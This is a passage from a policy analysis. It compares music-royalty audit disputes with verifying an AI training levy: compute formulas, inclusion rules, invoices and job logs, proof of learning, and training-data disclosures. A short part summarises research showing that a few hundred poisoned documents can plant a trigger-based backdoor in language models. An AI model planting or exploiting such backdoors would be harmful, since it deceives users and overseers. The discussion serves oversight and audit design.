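Spotify sold the audiobook hours separately for $9.99. With music priced at $10.99, the formula treats $5.76 of each $10.99 subscription as music revenue, a reduction of 48%. Burnson, Carman and Blumberg (2024) reported a consistent figure from the MLC, which complained that the change cut the revenue base by almost 50%. The royalty doesn't fall by exactly the same percentage, because the full formula has other parts. RouteNote, a music distributor, cited an estimate by industry insiders that songwriters and publishers could lose up to $150 million in the first year.

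The MLC sued in May 2024 for the unpaid royalties. It hadn't needed an audit to discover the change, because Spotify openly reported its plans as bundles. Publishers called the move a "cynical and potentially unlawful" trick, according to Complete Music Update. Spotify replied that publishers had themselves agreed to the rules on bundles in a 2022 settlement with the streaming services.

Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the case in January 2025. She found the rules unambiguous and held that audiobooks are a distinct product with "more than token value", as Hypebot's *MLC Spotify lawsuit dismissed, bundled royalties unchanged* (2025) reports. The MLC then amended its complaint to argue that even if Premium is a bundle, Spotify miscalculated the royalties, partly by overvaluing the audiobooks. If the court valued them at $3, for instance, the formula would count $8.63 of each subscription as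 music revenue instead of $5.76.

In November 2025 the MLC asked for permission to appeal the bundle ruling early. Torres refused on 1 September 2026, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling*. She also struck out Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out, because the law does not require the MLC to pursue every service at the same time. For now, calling Premium a bundle is lawful avoidance, and the value of the audiobooks is still in dispute.

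Sirius XM sells bundles of satellite radio, for which it pays a royalty of 15.5% of revenue, and internet radio, for which it pays a fixed royalty per play. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for both and streams 100 songs. If the full $20 counts as satellite revenue, the satellite royalty is $3.10. If Sirius XM attributes $8 to streaming, the satellite royalty falls to $1.86 and the streaming royalty, at 0.30 cents a play, is 30 cents, for a total of $2.16. Even if counting the full $20 as satellite revenue made the streaming plays free, the $8 split would cost Sirius XM less for any subscriber who streams up to about 413 songs a month.

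The $150 million lawsuit described earlier concerns this kind of split, and Sirius XM defends its method as fair. SoundExchange also claimed about $10 million for the 2018 payments that its auditor had examined. By September 2025 it put the total underpayment at $400 million, according to Complete Music Update (2025). The case has not yet produced a ruling on the method itself.

SoundExchange had already sued Sirius XM in 2013 over what it called "impermissible deductions and exemptions", according to Radio Ink's *Judge Strips SoundExchange of Legal Power to Enforce Royalties*. Sirius XM argued that it could exclude revenue attributable to pre-1972 recordings, which federal copyright didn't then protect. The court referred the question to the Copyright Royalty Board, the panel of judges that sets the rates and terms for these licences. In 2018 Sirius XM paid $150 million to settle claims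 going back to 2007.

SoundExchange's dispute with Music Choice has lasted longer and concerns a single phrase. Music Choice sends some of its channels to both cable subscribers and shops. It owes SoundExchange a percentage of its proceeds from the shops, which was 10% from 2009 to 2013 and 12.5% from 2014 to 2018. After an auditor examined Music Choice's returns for 2013 to 2016, SoundExchange concluded that the company had "systematically underreported" those proceeds, and sued in April 2019.

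The regulation defines the proceeds partly by reference to recordings used "for the sole purpose" of supplying businesses. Music Choice took this to mean that it owed royalties only on revenue from channels supplied exclusively to businesses. Suppose a company earns $40 million from shops and attributes it evenly to 50 channels, of which only five are exclusive to shops. At a royalty rate of 12.5%, it would owe $5 million on SoundExchange's reading and $500,000 on Music Choice's.

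Music Choice argued that the words "sole purpose" had to limit the charge in some way, or they would be redundant. SoundExchange said that this reading produced absurd results. The trial judge found the definition ambiguous and referred it to the Copyright Royalty Board in December 2021. In January 2025 the Board's *Ruling on Regulatory Interpretation for Business Establishment Services* (2025) rejected Music Choice's reading. The Board decided that the phrase limited only payments in goods or services, which Music Choice doesn't accept.

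Music Choice appealed, and the appeals court dismissed the case on 18 August 2026 without deciding who was right. In *Music Choice v. Copyright Royalty Board and Librarian of Congress*, Millett (2026) held for the court that the Board has no power to issue binding interpretations of its old rules. It can correct technical or clerical errors, but a dispute over "tens of millions of dollars" doesn't count as one. The Board also hadn't invited comment from other companies that had been subject to the same definition. The two sides can now return to the trial court, which will decide how much weight to give the Board's opinion.

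Auditing these returns was easier than settling what Music Choice owed. No binding ruling has done that, more than 13 years after the start of the audited period. Since a judge also found the definition ambiguous, this looks more like a genuine disagreement than evasion, although Music Choice chose a reading that strongly favoured itself.

A company can also dispute which type of service it runs. The MLC sued Pandora, an internet radio company owned by Sirius XM, in February 2024. The MLC argues that certain features make Pandora's free radio service "interactive", which would mean a higher royalty on the whole service. Pandora has been paying on the basis that the service is ordinary radio. In an April 2026 report to investors, Sirius XM said that both sides had asked the court to decide the case without a trial, and that a trial would otherwise begin on 30 June. Any listener can see the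 features, so the MLC could make its argument without inspecting Pandora's accounts.

### Who has the right to sue

A collecting society that finds an underpayment still needs a way to recover the money. Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald ruled that SoundExchange couldn't sue Sirius XM, basing her decision on the wording of the Copyright Act. The section that governs SoundExchange mentions "enforcement" only in a list of costs that SoundExchange can deduct from royalties, and the examples there are negotiation and arbitration, not lawsuits.

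Buchwald contrasted this with the next section of the Act, which expressly allows the MLC to sue in federal court. The Copyright Office had warned in 2015 that SoundExchange struggled to police licensees because it couldn't terminate their licences. When Congress amended both sections in 2018, it gave the MLC the power to sue but didn't let SoundExchange sue or terminate licences. Buchwald took this as a sign that the omission was deliberate.

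SoundExchange replies that Congress can't have meant it to collect royalties with no way to hold companies to account, and points out that it has sued many services over the years. Buchwald answered that those cases had settled, gone to the Board or involved other parts of the Act, so no court had directly decided the question.

Copyright owners can still sue on their own behalf, but this is a poor substitute for enforcement by a collecting society, which exists partly so that owners don't have to decide whether a claim is worth the legal fees. A record label entitled to 2% of a $10 million shortfall would be suing over $200,000, which might not cover its lawyers' fees.

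The ruling has affected another case. SoundExchange sued the speaker manufacturer Sonos in June 2025 for more than $3 million in royalties on its radio service. In December a judge in California paused the case until SoundExchange's appeal in the Sirius XM case is over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sonos Gets SoundExchange Royalty Suit Pause for Sirius XM Appeal* (2025). Music Choice could raise the same objection when its case resumes in Washington. Buchwald's decision doesn't bind the court there, and Millett didn't address the point.

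SoundExchange can still audit companies, and it announced a new audit of Sirius XM four months after losing the case. But a company that knows SoundExchange can't sue has less reason to pay any shortfall the auditor finds. Legislators who set up a training levy would need to give the collector an express right to sue.

### What audits found and what they missed

Auditors uncovered the disputed figures in two of these cases. In the others, the society learned of the problem from a company's own returns or from something anyone could see.

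| Method | Case | Sum at stake | How it came to light | Could an audit find it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling from abroad | Opus | Not public | Websites aimed at Dutch buyers | Only once the society had identified the seller | EU Court required a way to collect |
| Selling from abroad | Amazon | €1.86 million for six months | Public sales in Austria | Yes, for the amount | EU Court set tests for the Austrian courts |
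| Use after a licence ended | GMR v. Music Choice | Up to $14.25 million | Expired licence and public broadcasts | Not needed | Settled with no ruling |
| Product outside the definition | Diamond Rio | Levy of up to 2% per device | Product on open sale | No, because nothing was owed | Lawful |
| Service outside the definition | Strato | Not public | Service on open sale | No, unless national law covers cloud storage | Countries may exempt cloud companies |
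| Reclassifying revenue | Spotify | Perhaps $150 million in the first year | Spotify's own returns | Yes, for the calculation | Bundle lawful; valuation in dispute |
| Reclassifying revenue | Sirius XM | $10 million for 2018; $400 million claimed in all | Audit, for 2018 | Yes | Dismissed because SoundExchange couldn't sue; under appeal |
| Reclassifying revenue | Music Choice | Tens of millions of dollars | Audit of 2013 to 2016 | Yes | Back in the trial court |
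| Type of service | Pandora | Not public | Features visible to listeners | Only in part, since the dispute is about the law | Awaiting a ruling or trial in April 2026 |

Audits are good at finding revenue that a company has recorded in its ledger but left out of its return. The auditor can see the full amount, the deduction and the method behind it. In the Sirius XM and Music Choice cases, the parties then disagreed about whether the rules allowed the deduction, which an accountant can't settle. A clearer definition of revenue would probably have saved more time than a more thorough audit.

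Even when a problem could be found without an audit, measuring it could still require the company's records. Austro-Mechana could see that Amazon was selling discs but needed Amazon's accounts to know how many. The MLC could see from Spotify's returns that Premium had become a bundle, and an auditor could check the prices and subscriber numbers used to calculate the royalty.

Audits could not reach sellers the society had never heard of, because an audit notice needs a name and an address. The American rules described earlier also apply only to companies that use the licence. To find unregistered sellers, a society has to look outside its own files, for example by placing test orders, asking registered shops about rivals with suspiciously low prices, or getting sales records from online marketplaces. Registered shops have reason to help because they lose customers to sellers that don't pay.

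These methods work because somebody eventually has to offer the discs for sale or play the songs in public. A company that trains an AI model and keeps it in-house doesn't have to do anything similarly public.

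## Checking a declared figure for training compute

Outsiders may never hear of a model that a company keeps in-house. But once the company has declared a training run, an auditor can estimate the compute it used either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips it ran on. The two estimates should roughly agree.

### The two formulas

The first method uses the model's design. If *N* is the number of parameters (the weights in the network) and *D* is the number of training tokens, the compute *C* in FLOP is

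*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* should include only these "active" parameters. The formula leaves out some smaller items, such as the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

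The second method uses the hardware. If *n* chips run for *t* seconds, each with a peak speed of *p* operations per second, then

*C* = *n* × *t* × *p* × *u*,

where *u* is utilisation, the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so *u* is well below 100%. In a simplified example, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At 40% utilisation it would perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁹.

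Suppose a developer trains Model D, which has 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters, on 4 × 10¹³ tokens. The first formula gives 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer used 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, for about 139 days (12 million seconds). The second formula gives the same total:

20,000 × 12,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10²⁵.

Utilisation is the easiest of these inputs to understate. An inspector can count chips and look up their peak speed, but utilisation is an average over several months that the developer calculates from its own logs. If the developer declares 30% instead of 40%, the total falls by a quarter, to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At the earlier illustrative rate of $200,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would pay $4.8 million less in levy.

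The first formula can catch this. For a model of D's size, 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP implies 30 trillion training tokens. If the developer's technical documentation for the EU gives 40 trillion, one of the figures is wrong. To make the figures agree, the developer would also have to understate the tokens or the parameters, and an auditor with access to the weights can count the parameters.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Many can do 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed of 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak speed on its return, it would declare only half the true total. A return therefore needs to state the number format.

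Without the developer's records, an estimate of training compute can change severalfold depending on the hardware, arithmetic precision and utilisation assumed. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) asked what Anthropic's recent compute figures mean for verification. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that he had previously put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, but that the true figure could be a quarter of that. His new guess assumes half as much computing hardware, 16-bit arithmetic and lower utilisation.

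### What to include in the total

After pre-training Model D, the developer uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds the threshold in California and New York only if this compute is counted, which brings the total to 1.11 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As with Spotify's bundles, the result can depend on a definition even when every record is accurate.

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, a body formed by major technology companies, published guidance on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) disagree with much of this guidance in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, though they knew of no other openly available guidelines. By their account, the Forum would let the method vary with context, count only end-to-end training, and exclude recomputation and discarded branches. They would count all the compute a developer uses on a project,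 because a developer can shift work into any activity that the rules exempt.

The developer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned.

Heim and Koessler recommended following the Forum's guidance. They thought the exact method wasn't critical because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that pace, a developer whose largest run was 30% below a threshold would cross it in about three months. The argument is weaker now that some leading models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP, and it doesn't suit a levy, where a 30% difference in compute changes the bill by 30%.

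Discarded runs are perhaps the most contentious item. Suppose the developer abandoned its first attempt at Model D after 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That attempt contributed nothing to D's weights, so including it would make D look more capable than it is. But the developer probably learned something from the failure, and if discarded runs are exempt from the levy, it has a reason to label as many runs as possible as discarded. The abandoned model may also still be on the company's servers. A separate entry for it would be more useful to a regulator than adding its compute to D's or leaving it out.

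To save memory, chips can discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed, which is called recomputation. Repeating every calculation in the model's forward pass would add two operations to the six in the first formula. Suppose Model D repeated half of them, which took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Forum has a good reason to exclude these repeats, because they don't improve the model, but they do keep the chips busy and so raise utilisation. If utilisation is 40% counting only necessary operations, it is about 47% counting all operations. An auditor who doesn't know which figure the developer has declared may find a discrepancy in an honest return.

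Generating synthetic data takes about 2 FLOP per token for each active parameter of the model that generates it. A model with 10¹² active parameters would have used 10²⁵ FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens for D's training set.

If the same model acted as D's teacher, Casper and colleagues would also include the compute used to train it in D's count. At 40 trillion tokens, that is 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice D's own total. A levy on that basis could charge more than once for the same compute, since one teacher may train ten students. The collector could charge for the teacher once and require each student's return to refer to it. A safety regulator would still want to see the teacher's compute next to the student's.

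Heim and Koessler oppose counting fine-tuning or any other post-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. The highest share they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14%, but Model D's reinforcement learning adds 16%. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which suggests that a regulator should at least know about them. Their practical objection is stronger. Many companies may fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and a total that changed each time would be impossible to maintain.

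The EU deals with that problem by setting a cut-off at deployment. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, covers only work meant to enhance the model "prior to deployment", which would include Model D's reinforcement learning but not an update after release. The recital doesn't mention discarded runs or recomputation. A developer could argue that an abandoned run never enhanced "the model", because it produced a different one.

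| Item for Model D | FLOP | Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues describe it | Casper and colleagues | EU Recital 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Discarded run | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Recomputation | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Unclear |
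| **Total without the teacher** | | **11.1 × 10²⁵** | **15.7 × 10²⁵** | **12.1 to 15.7 × 10²⁵** |
| Training the teacher | 24 × 10²⁵ | Probably not | Yes | Unclear |

Even Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out activities that only reduce risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from the data or training the model to refuse criminal requests. Counting these activities would discourage them. The developer would have to justify each exemption in writing, since work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too.

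Casper and colleagues would also exempt models and datasets that anyone can download for free, partly because their compute is often impossible to trace. A developer could exploit this by releasing a half-finished model, downloading it again and counting from zero. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. The exemption is still a problem for safety oversight, because a company that fine-tunes another developer's powerful open model could declare very little compute and have a very capable model. They note that a 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, had a second threshold for this situation.

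Casper and colleagues' most useful proposal for a levy is an itemised report that lists each activity and gives reasons for any estimate or exemption. A levy collector could then charge for some lines and a safety regulator could add up others, without the developer having to file a second return. Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but uses a lot. A developer that buys outputs from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but it will have a bill showing what they cost.

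### Invoices, chips, power and logs

Bills can also help an auditor check the compute figure itself. Model D's pre-training took about 67 million chip-hours (20,000 chips for 3,333 hours). At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a cloud provider would have charged about $133 million. If the developer paid only $100 million at that price, it can't have trained the model it describes.

An invoice is much less useful for finding a run that the developer left out. Anthropic's bill for computing and the infrastructure behind it came to almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). At that rate, a run of D's size would account for less than 1% of the company's spending over the 139 days. Most of the computing a large developer buys may go towards answering customers' questions or running experiments, and a bill for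 chip-hours doesn't distinguish those uses from training.

A chip inventory sets an upper limit on how much training compute a developer could have used. The auditor can compare purchase records with the machines in the data centre and with what the seller says it delivered. If the auditor finds 20,000 chips where the developer declared 12,000, that is a serious problem. But the inventory misses any chips the developer rented elsewhere.

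Electricity meters show when a site was busy. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, Model D's cluster would draw 28 megawatts and use about 93 gigawatt-hours over the run. The utility company measures consumption independently, which makes the figure hard to falsify. However, chips that are waiting for data still use a lot of power, so meter readings would be little help in telling 30% utilisation from 40%. They also can't reliably separate training from other heavy use.

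Job logs are the most informative source. The software that schedules work on a cluster records which chips each job used and for how long, and training software usually records how many tokens the model processes per second. An auditor can calculate utilisation directly from these records. But the developer controls the logs, and if it owns its data centres, no cloud provider has a second copy.

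The best approach is to account for every chip-hour. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, which gives it 667 million chip-hours over the 139 days. It logs 300 million for customers, 200 million for experiments, 67 million for Model D, and 80 million for idle time and repairs. That leaves 20 million unexplained. This is only 3% of the total, but at the same speed it amounts to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

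The hours labelled "experiments" could hide even more. They are enough for three runs of Model D's size, so the auditor would have to sample the jobs under that label and check what they were. A royalty accountant would struggle to do this without an engineer.

Researchers have proposed a stronger check, called proof of learning, in which the auditor repeats part of the training. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of each saved copy, so that any later changes can be detected. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, trains the earlier copy on the same data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy.

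If Model D's developer saved 1,000 copies of the model during training and understated the compute used in a tenth of the intervals between them, an auditor who repeated five intervals would have a 41% chance of catching the understatement. Repeating 30 would raise the chance to 96% and cost about $4 million in chip time. The repeated results never match the originals exactly, because large clusters round numbers slightly differently each time. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat, since the model generates its own training data as it learns. Published demonstrations have used far smaller models, and a developer may not want to give an outsider its weights and data.

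Proof of learning can confirm how a model got from its random starting weights to its finished ones, but it can't show that the developer trained nothing else. It doesn't cover discarded runs, experiments or undeclared teacher models, so the items whose inclusion is most disputed are also the hardest to verify.

Heim and Koessler point out that cloud companies could confirm how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's technical secrets. This would work well for checking the total, but working out how much went to training rather than other uses would still require the developer's logs or closer inspection.

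Some of the access needed to check a declared figure may be on its way. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to host them at the company. They would monitor, among other things, how the company allocates its compute. The arrangement is voluntary, and the company could presumably end it. A new California law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also presents recommendations for compulsory independent testing and verification at every stage, including training. Auditors with those powers could check compute during the same visit.

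### Whether compute still identifies dangerous models

An accurate compute figure is useful to a safety regulator only if compute is still related to danger. Heim and Koessler made the standard case for compute thresholds in 2024. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Cutting compute to escape a rule usually makes the model worse. A threshold also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive.

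They called compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk, so they wanted officials to use thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models to look at. Tests of the model would then determine what safeguards it needs. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability, though probably gradually.

It has since weakened a good deal. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. As backslashN notes, Anthropic said that many of the models used "considerably less" and that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having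 used more than 10²⁶. Some of the others might exceed it too if Anthropic included the compute for discarded runs and teacher models, as Casper and colleagues would.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers one measure of how fast efficiency has improved. Patel and Han took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

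If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute it would have needed in 2019, an improvement of roughly 1.9 times a year. After three years at that rate, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, when President Biden's order set that threshold. This is only a rough guide, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of the threshold, and covered only public methods and pre-training. The leading companies' private methods may have improved faster.

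There are signs that progress in pretraining has recently sped up. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The trend alone doesn't show whether OpenAI used more compute or used it better. A regulator with an audited compute figure for each model could start to separate the two.

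Better algorithms also make verification harder. backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances while authorities monitored every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are now enough, more of them will go unmonitored. Nesov, in reply, is less pessimistic, guessing that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that this year's improvements have made training about three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a very large run.

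A lower threshold is the simplest response. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that the company had regarded a threshold of 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law. He expects Anthropic's newer proposal of 10²⁵ to affect the company more than most other developers, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

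If the threshold were lower, more companies would have to file and officials would have more harmless models to look through. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to raise it over time, for example if models just above it turned out to pose little risk. Including some harmless models seems reasonable when the return takes a few hours to complete, but it would be harder to justify if crossing the threshold also triggered expensive tests.

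Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on how well their models predict text after pre-training. Kaplan agrees that this measure is good for forecasting a model's strength, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning. It would therefore give Model A and Model C from the earlier example the same score, even though C is much better at AI research. Capability tests would distinguish them, but only after the developer had trained C. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with such tests, or with the number of users, to identify models that one measure alone would miss.

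How well compute works as a filter also depends on how it is added up. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Model C if the rule added the compute used to train Model A to C's own, but not if it counted each run separately. Model B would fall below the threshold unless the developer also declared that B had learned from A.

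## Checking declarations of training data and model lineage

A developer can declare Model B's compute honestly but leave out that B learned from Model A. To catch this, an auditor has to check where B's training data came from. This is harder than checking compute, a single number that the auditor can estimate in two ways. A training set may contain billions of documents, and the finished model contains no list of them.

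### What rightsholders and regulators each need

A collecting society needs to know which works a developer used, who owns them and what share of the data they made up. It can tolerate small errors, because a publisher credited with 1.0% of the data instead of 1.1% still gets most of its money. A safety regulator, however, often cares about material that makes up a tiny share of the data.

A regulator has good reason to ask what a developer filtered out of its training data, because filtering can limit a model's dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues, 2025) compares models of 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without text about dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and performed as well on other subjects. They also resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training on it.

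Poisoned data, which someone plants to give a model a hidden fault, can be even scarcer. Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. That number barely changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. It is uncertain whether it holds for much larger models or more harmful faults. If it did, the poison would make up about one part in a hundred million of Model D's 40 trillion tokens.

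Suppose Model D's developer files the following entry, and every figure in it is correct.

| Entry in the return | What the collecting society can do | What the regulator still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages: 30 trillion tokens, with each domain's share | Pay site owners in proportion | Whether anyone planted poisoned pages |
| Synthetic text: 5 trillion tokens, no rightsholder | Pay nobody | Which model wrote it |
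| Source code: 3 trillion tokens, openly licensed | Check the licences | Whether it includes working malware |
| Books: 1 trillion tokens, with a list of titles | Pay authors and publishers | Whether any contain questions from safety tests |
| News: 0.6 trillion tokens, with a list of titles | Deduct titles licensed directly | Little of importance |
| Journals: 0.4 trillion tokens, 40 million articles from named publishers | Pay the publishers | Whether the developer removed papers on making viruses spread more easily |

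The society could use this entry to divide the whole levy correctly. If 10,000 of the journal articles described dangerous work on viruses, they would total about 100 million tokens. At the earlier illustrative rate of 20 cents per million tokens, they would account for $20 of an $8 million bill, and a royalty auditor would not look for an error that small.

The developer should also tell the regulator which hazardous subjects it screened for and how much it removed, how it looked for tampering, whether it searched for test questions, and which models wrote the synthetic text. Some of the answers should stay confidential. For example, a public list of the papers a developer had removed as too dangerous would help people who want to misuse them find them.

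### Published summaries in Europe and California

The EU's compulsory public summaries are the best evidence so far of what developers disclose when they fill in a common form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights. Developers have to describe how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but this requirement doesn't cover virology papers, which are legal. The Commission also expressly excludes data choices developers make to improve a model's capabilities.

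The form would not satisfy a collecting society either. A developer has to state only whether it has licensed works and whether the licences cover text, images or something else. For scraped websites, it has to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, though small companies can list fewer. The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the form properly, but does not check whether particular works were in the training set.

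Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. They scored each check as met, partly met or unmet, then averaged the scores into grades for transparency and usefulness, giving more weight to the important checks. In January 2026 they found only five documents to grade. None came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though the duty had applied to new models since August 2025.

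The best summary, for the Swiss public model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%, although Microsoft had not labelled that document as its official summary. Blankvoort and colleagues graded how well developers had filled in the form, but could not compare the answers with the data. Bria AI scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

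Large developers began to publish training data summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the research group behind the study had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026. Most developers that used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did not say which version they used, so nobody could look up which pages it contained. No developer had listed the websites it scraped. Mistral had not named its crawler, and site owners need the name to block it.

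According to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the count has since reached 80, and another 46 models apparently lack a summary. Summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned C or C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. The threat of fines seems to have led developers to publish many more summaries without making them much more informative.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. OpenAI names Common Crawl and its own crawler, GPTBot. Where the template requires a list of domains, it describes kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". It gives the size of the text data as more than 10 trillion tokens, the top band. It ticks "Other" instead of yes or no when asked whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and explains that it enters into broad partnerships. A collecting society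 could not work out from this summary which works to exempt from a levy.

OpenAI dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as older material that somebody else collected, but the summary doesn't give one. An auditor with access to the company could settle this by asking.

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has produced even less. It sets no standard form for disclosures, and the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Shen, Liu and colleagues found in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that the statements from those two companies and Google were too general to act on.

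Shen and colleagues trace the problem partly to incentives. AB 2013 puts no agency in charge of enforcement, and the researchers expect the state to rely on a consumer law with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits using particular books may face a copyright claim worth far more, so disclosing little is the smaller financial risk. A levy that came with a licence would remove some of the copyright risk by making the declared use lawful.

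xAI sued to block the law even though it requires only broad statements. The company lost its request for a preliminary injunction in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The case has since gone to the federal appeals court for the western states, where the Knight Institute defends the law in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

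### What discovery found in Bartz v. Anthropic

Litigation can force developers to disclose much more about their training data. In August 2024 three authors, including Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic for copying their books. That March, Anthropic's public description of the training data for its Claude 3 models had listed public information from the internet, private data from third parties, work by contractors and data the company generated itself. Readers could not tell from it which books Anthropic held or how it had obtained them.

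American courts let each side demand documents and sworn testimony from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling drew on evidence from discovery to describe how Anthropic acquired books. In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. The company then downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and two million from another. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the originals away.

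Judge Alsup held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not (Kochetkov, 2026, *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*). Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

The legal result depended on how Anthropic had obtained each copy. A return that listed only titles and token counts would not have shown this, since a pirated novel and a purchased one contain the same words. Anthropic also kept pirated books after deciding not to train on them, and even an accurate return about training data would have omitted those. To find such copies, an auditor has to examine purchase records, download logs and storage as well as the training set.

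Discovery is a poor model for routine oversight, though. It took a lawsuit and many months, and the authors' lawyers had no reason to ask about viruses or backdoors. It also hasn't led to fuller public descriptions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to printed material in only one sentence, which states that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts".

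### Testing whether a model has seen a text

An outsider with no access to the training data can try membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. It works because models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than new text.

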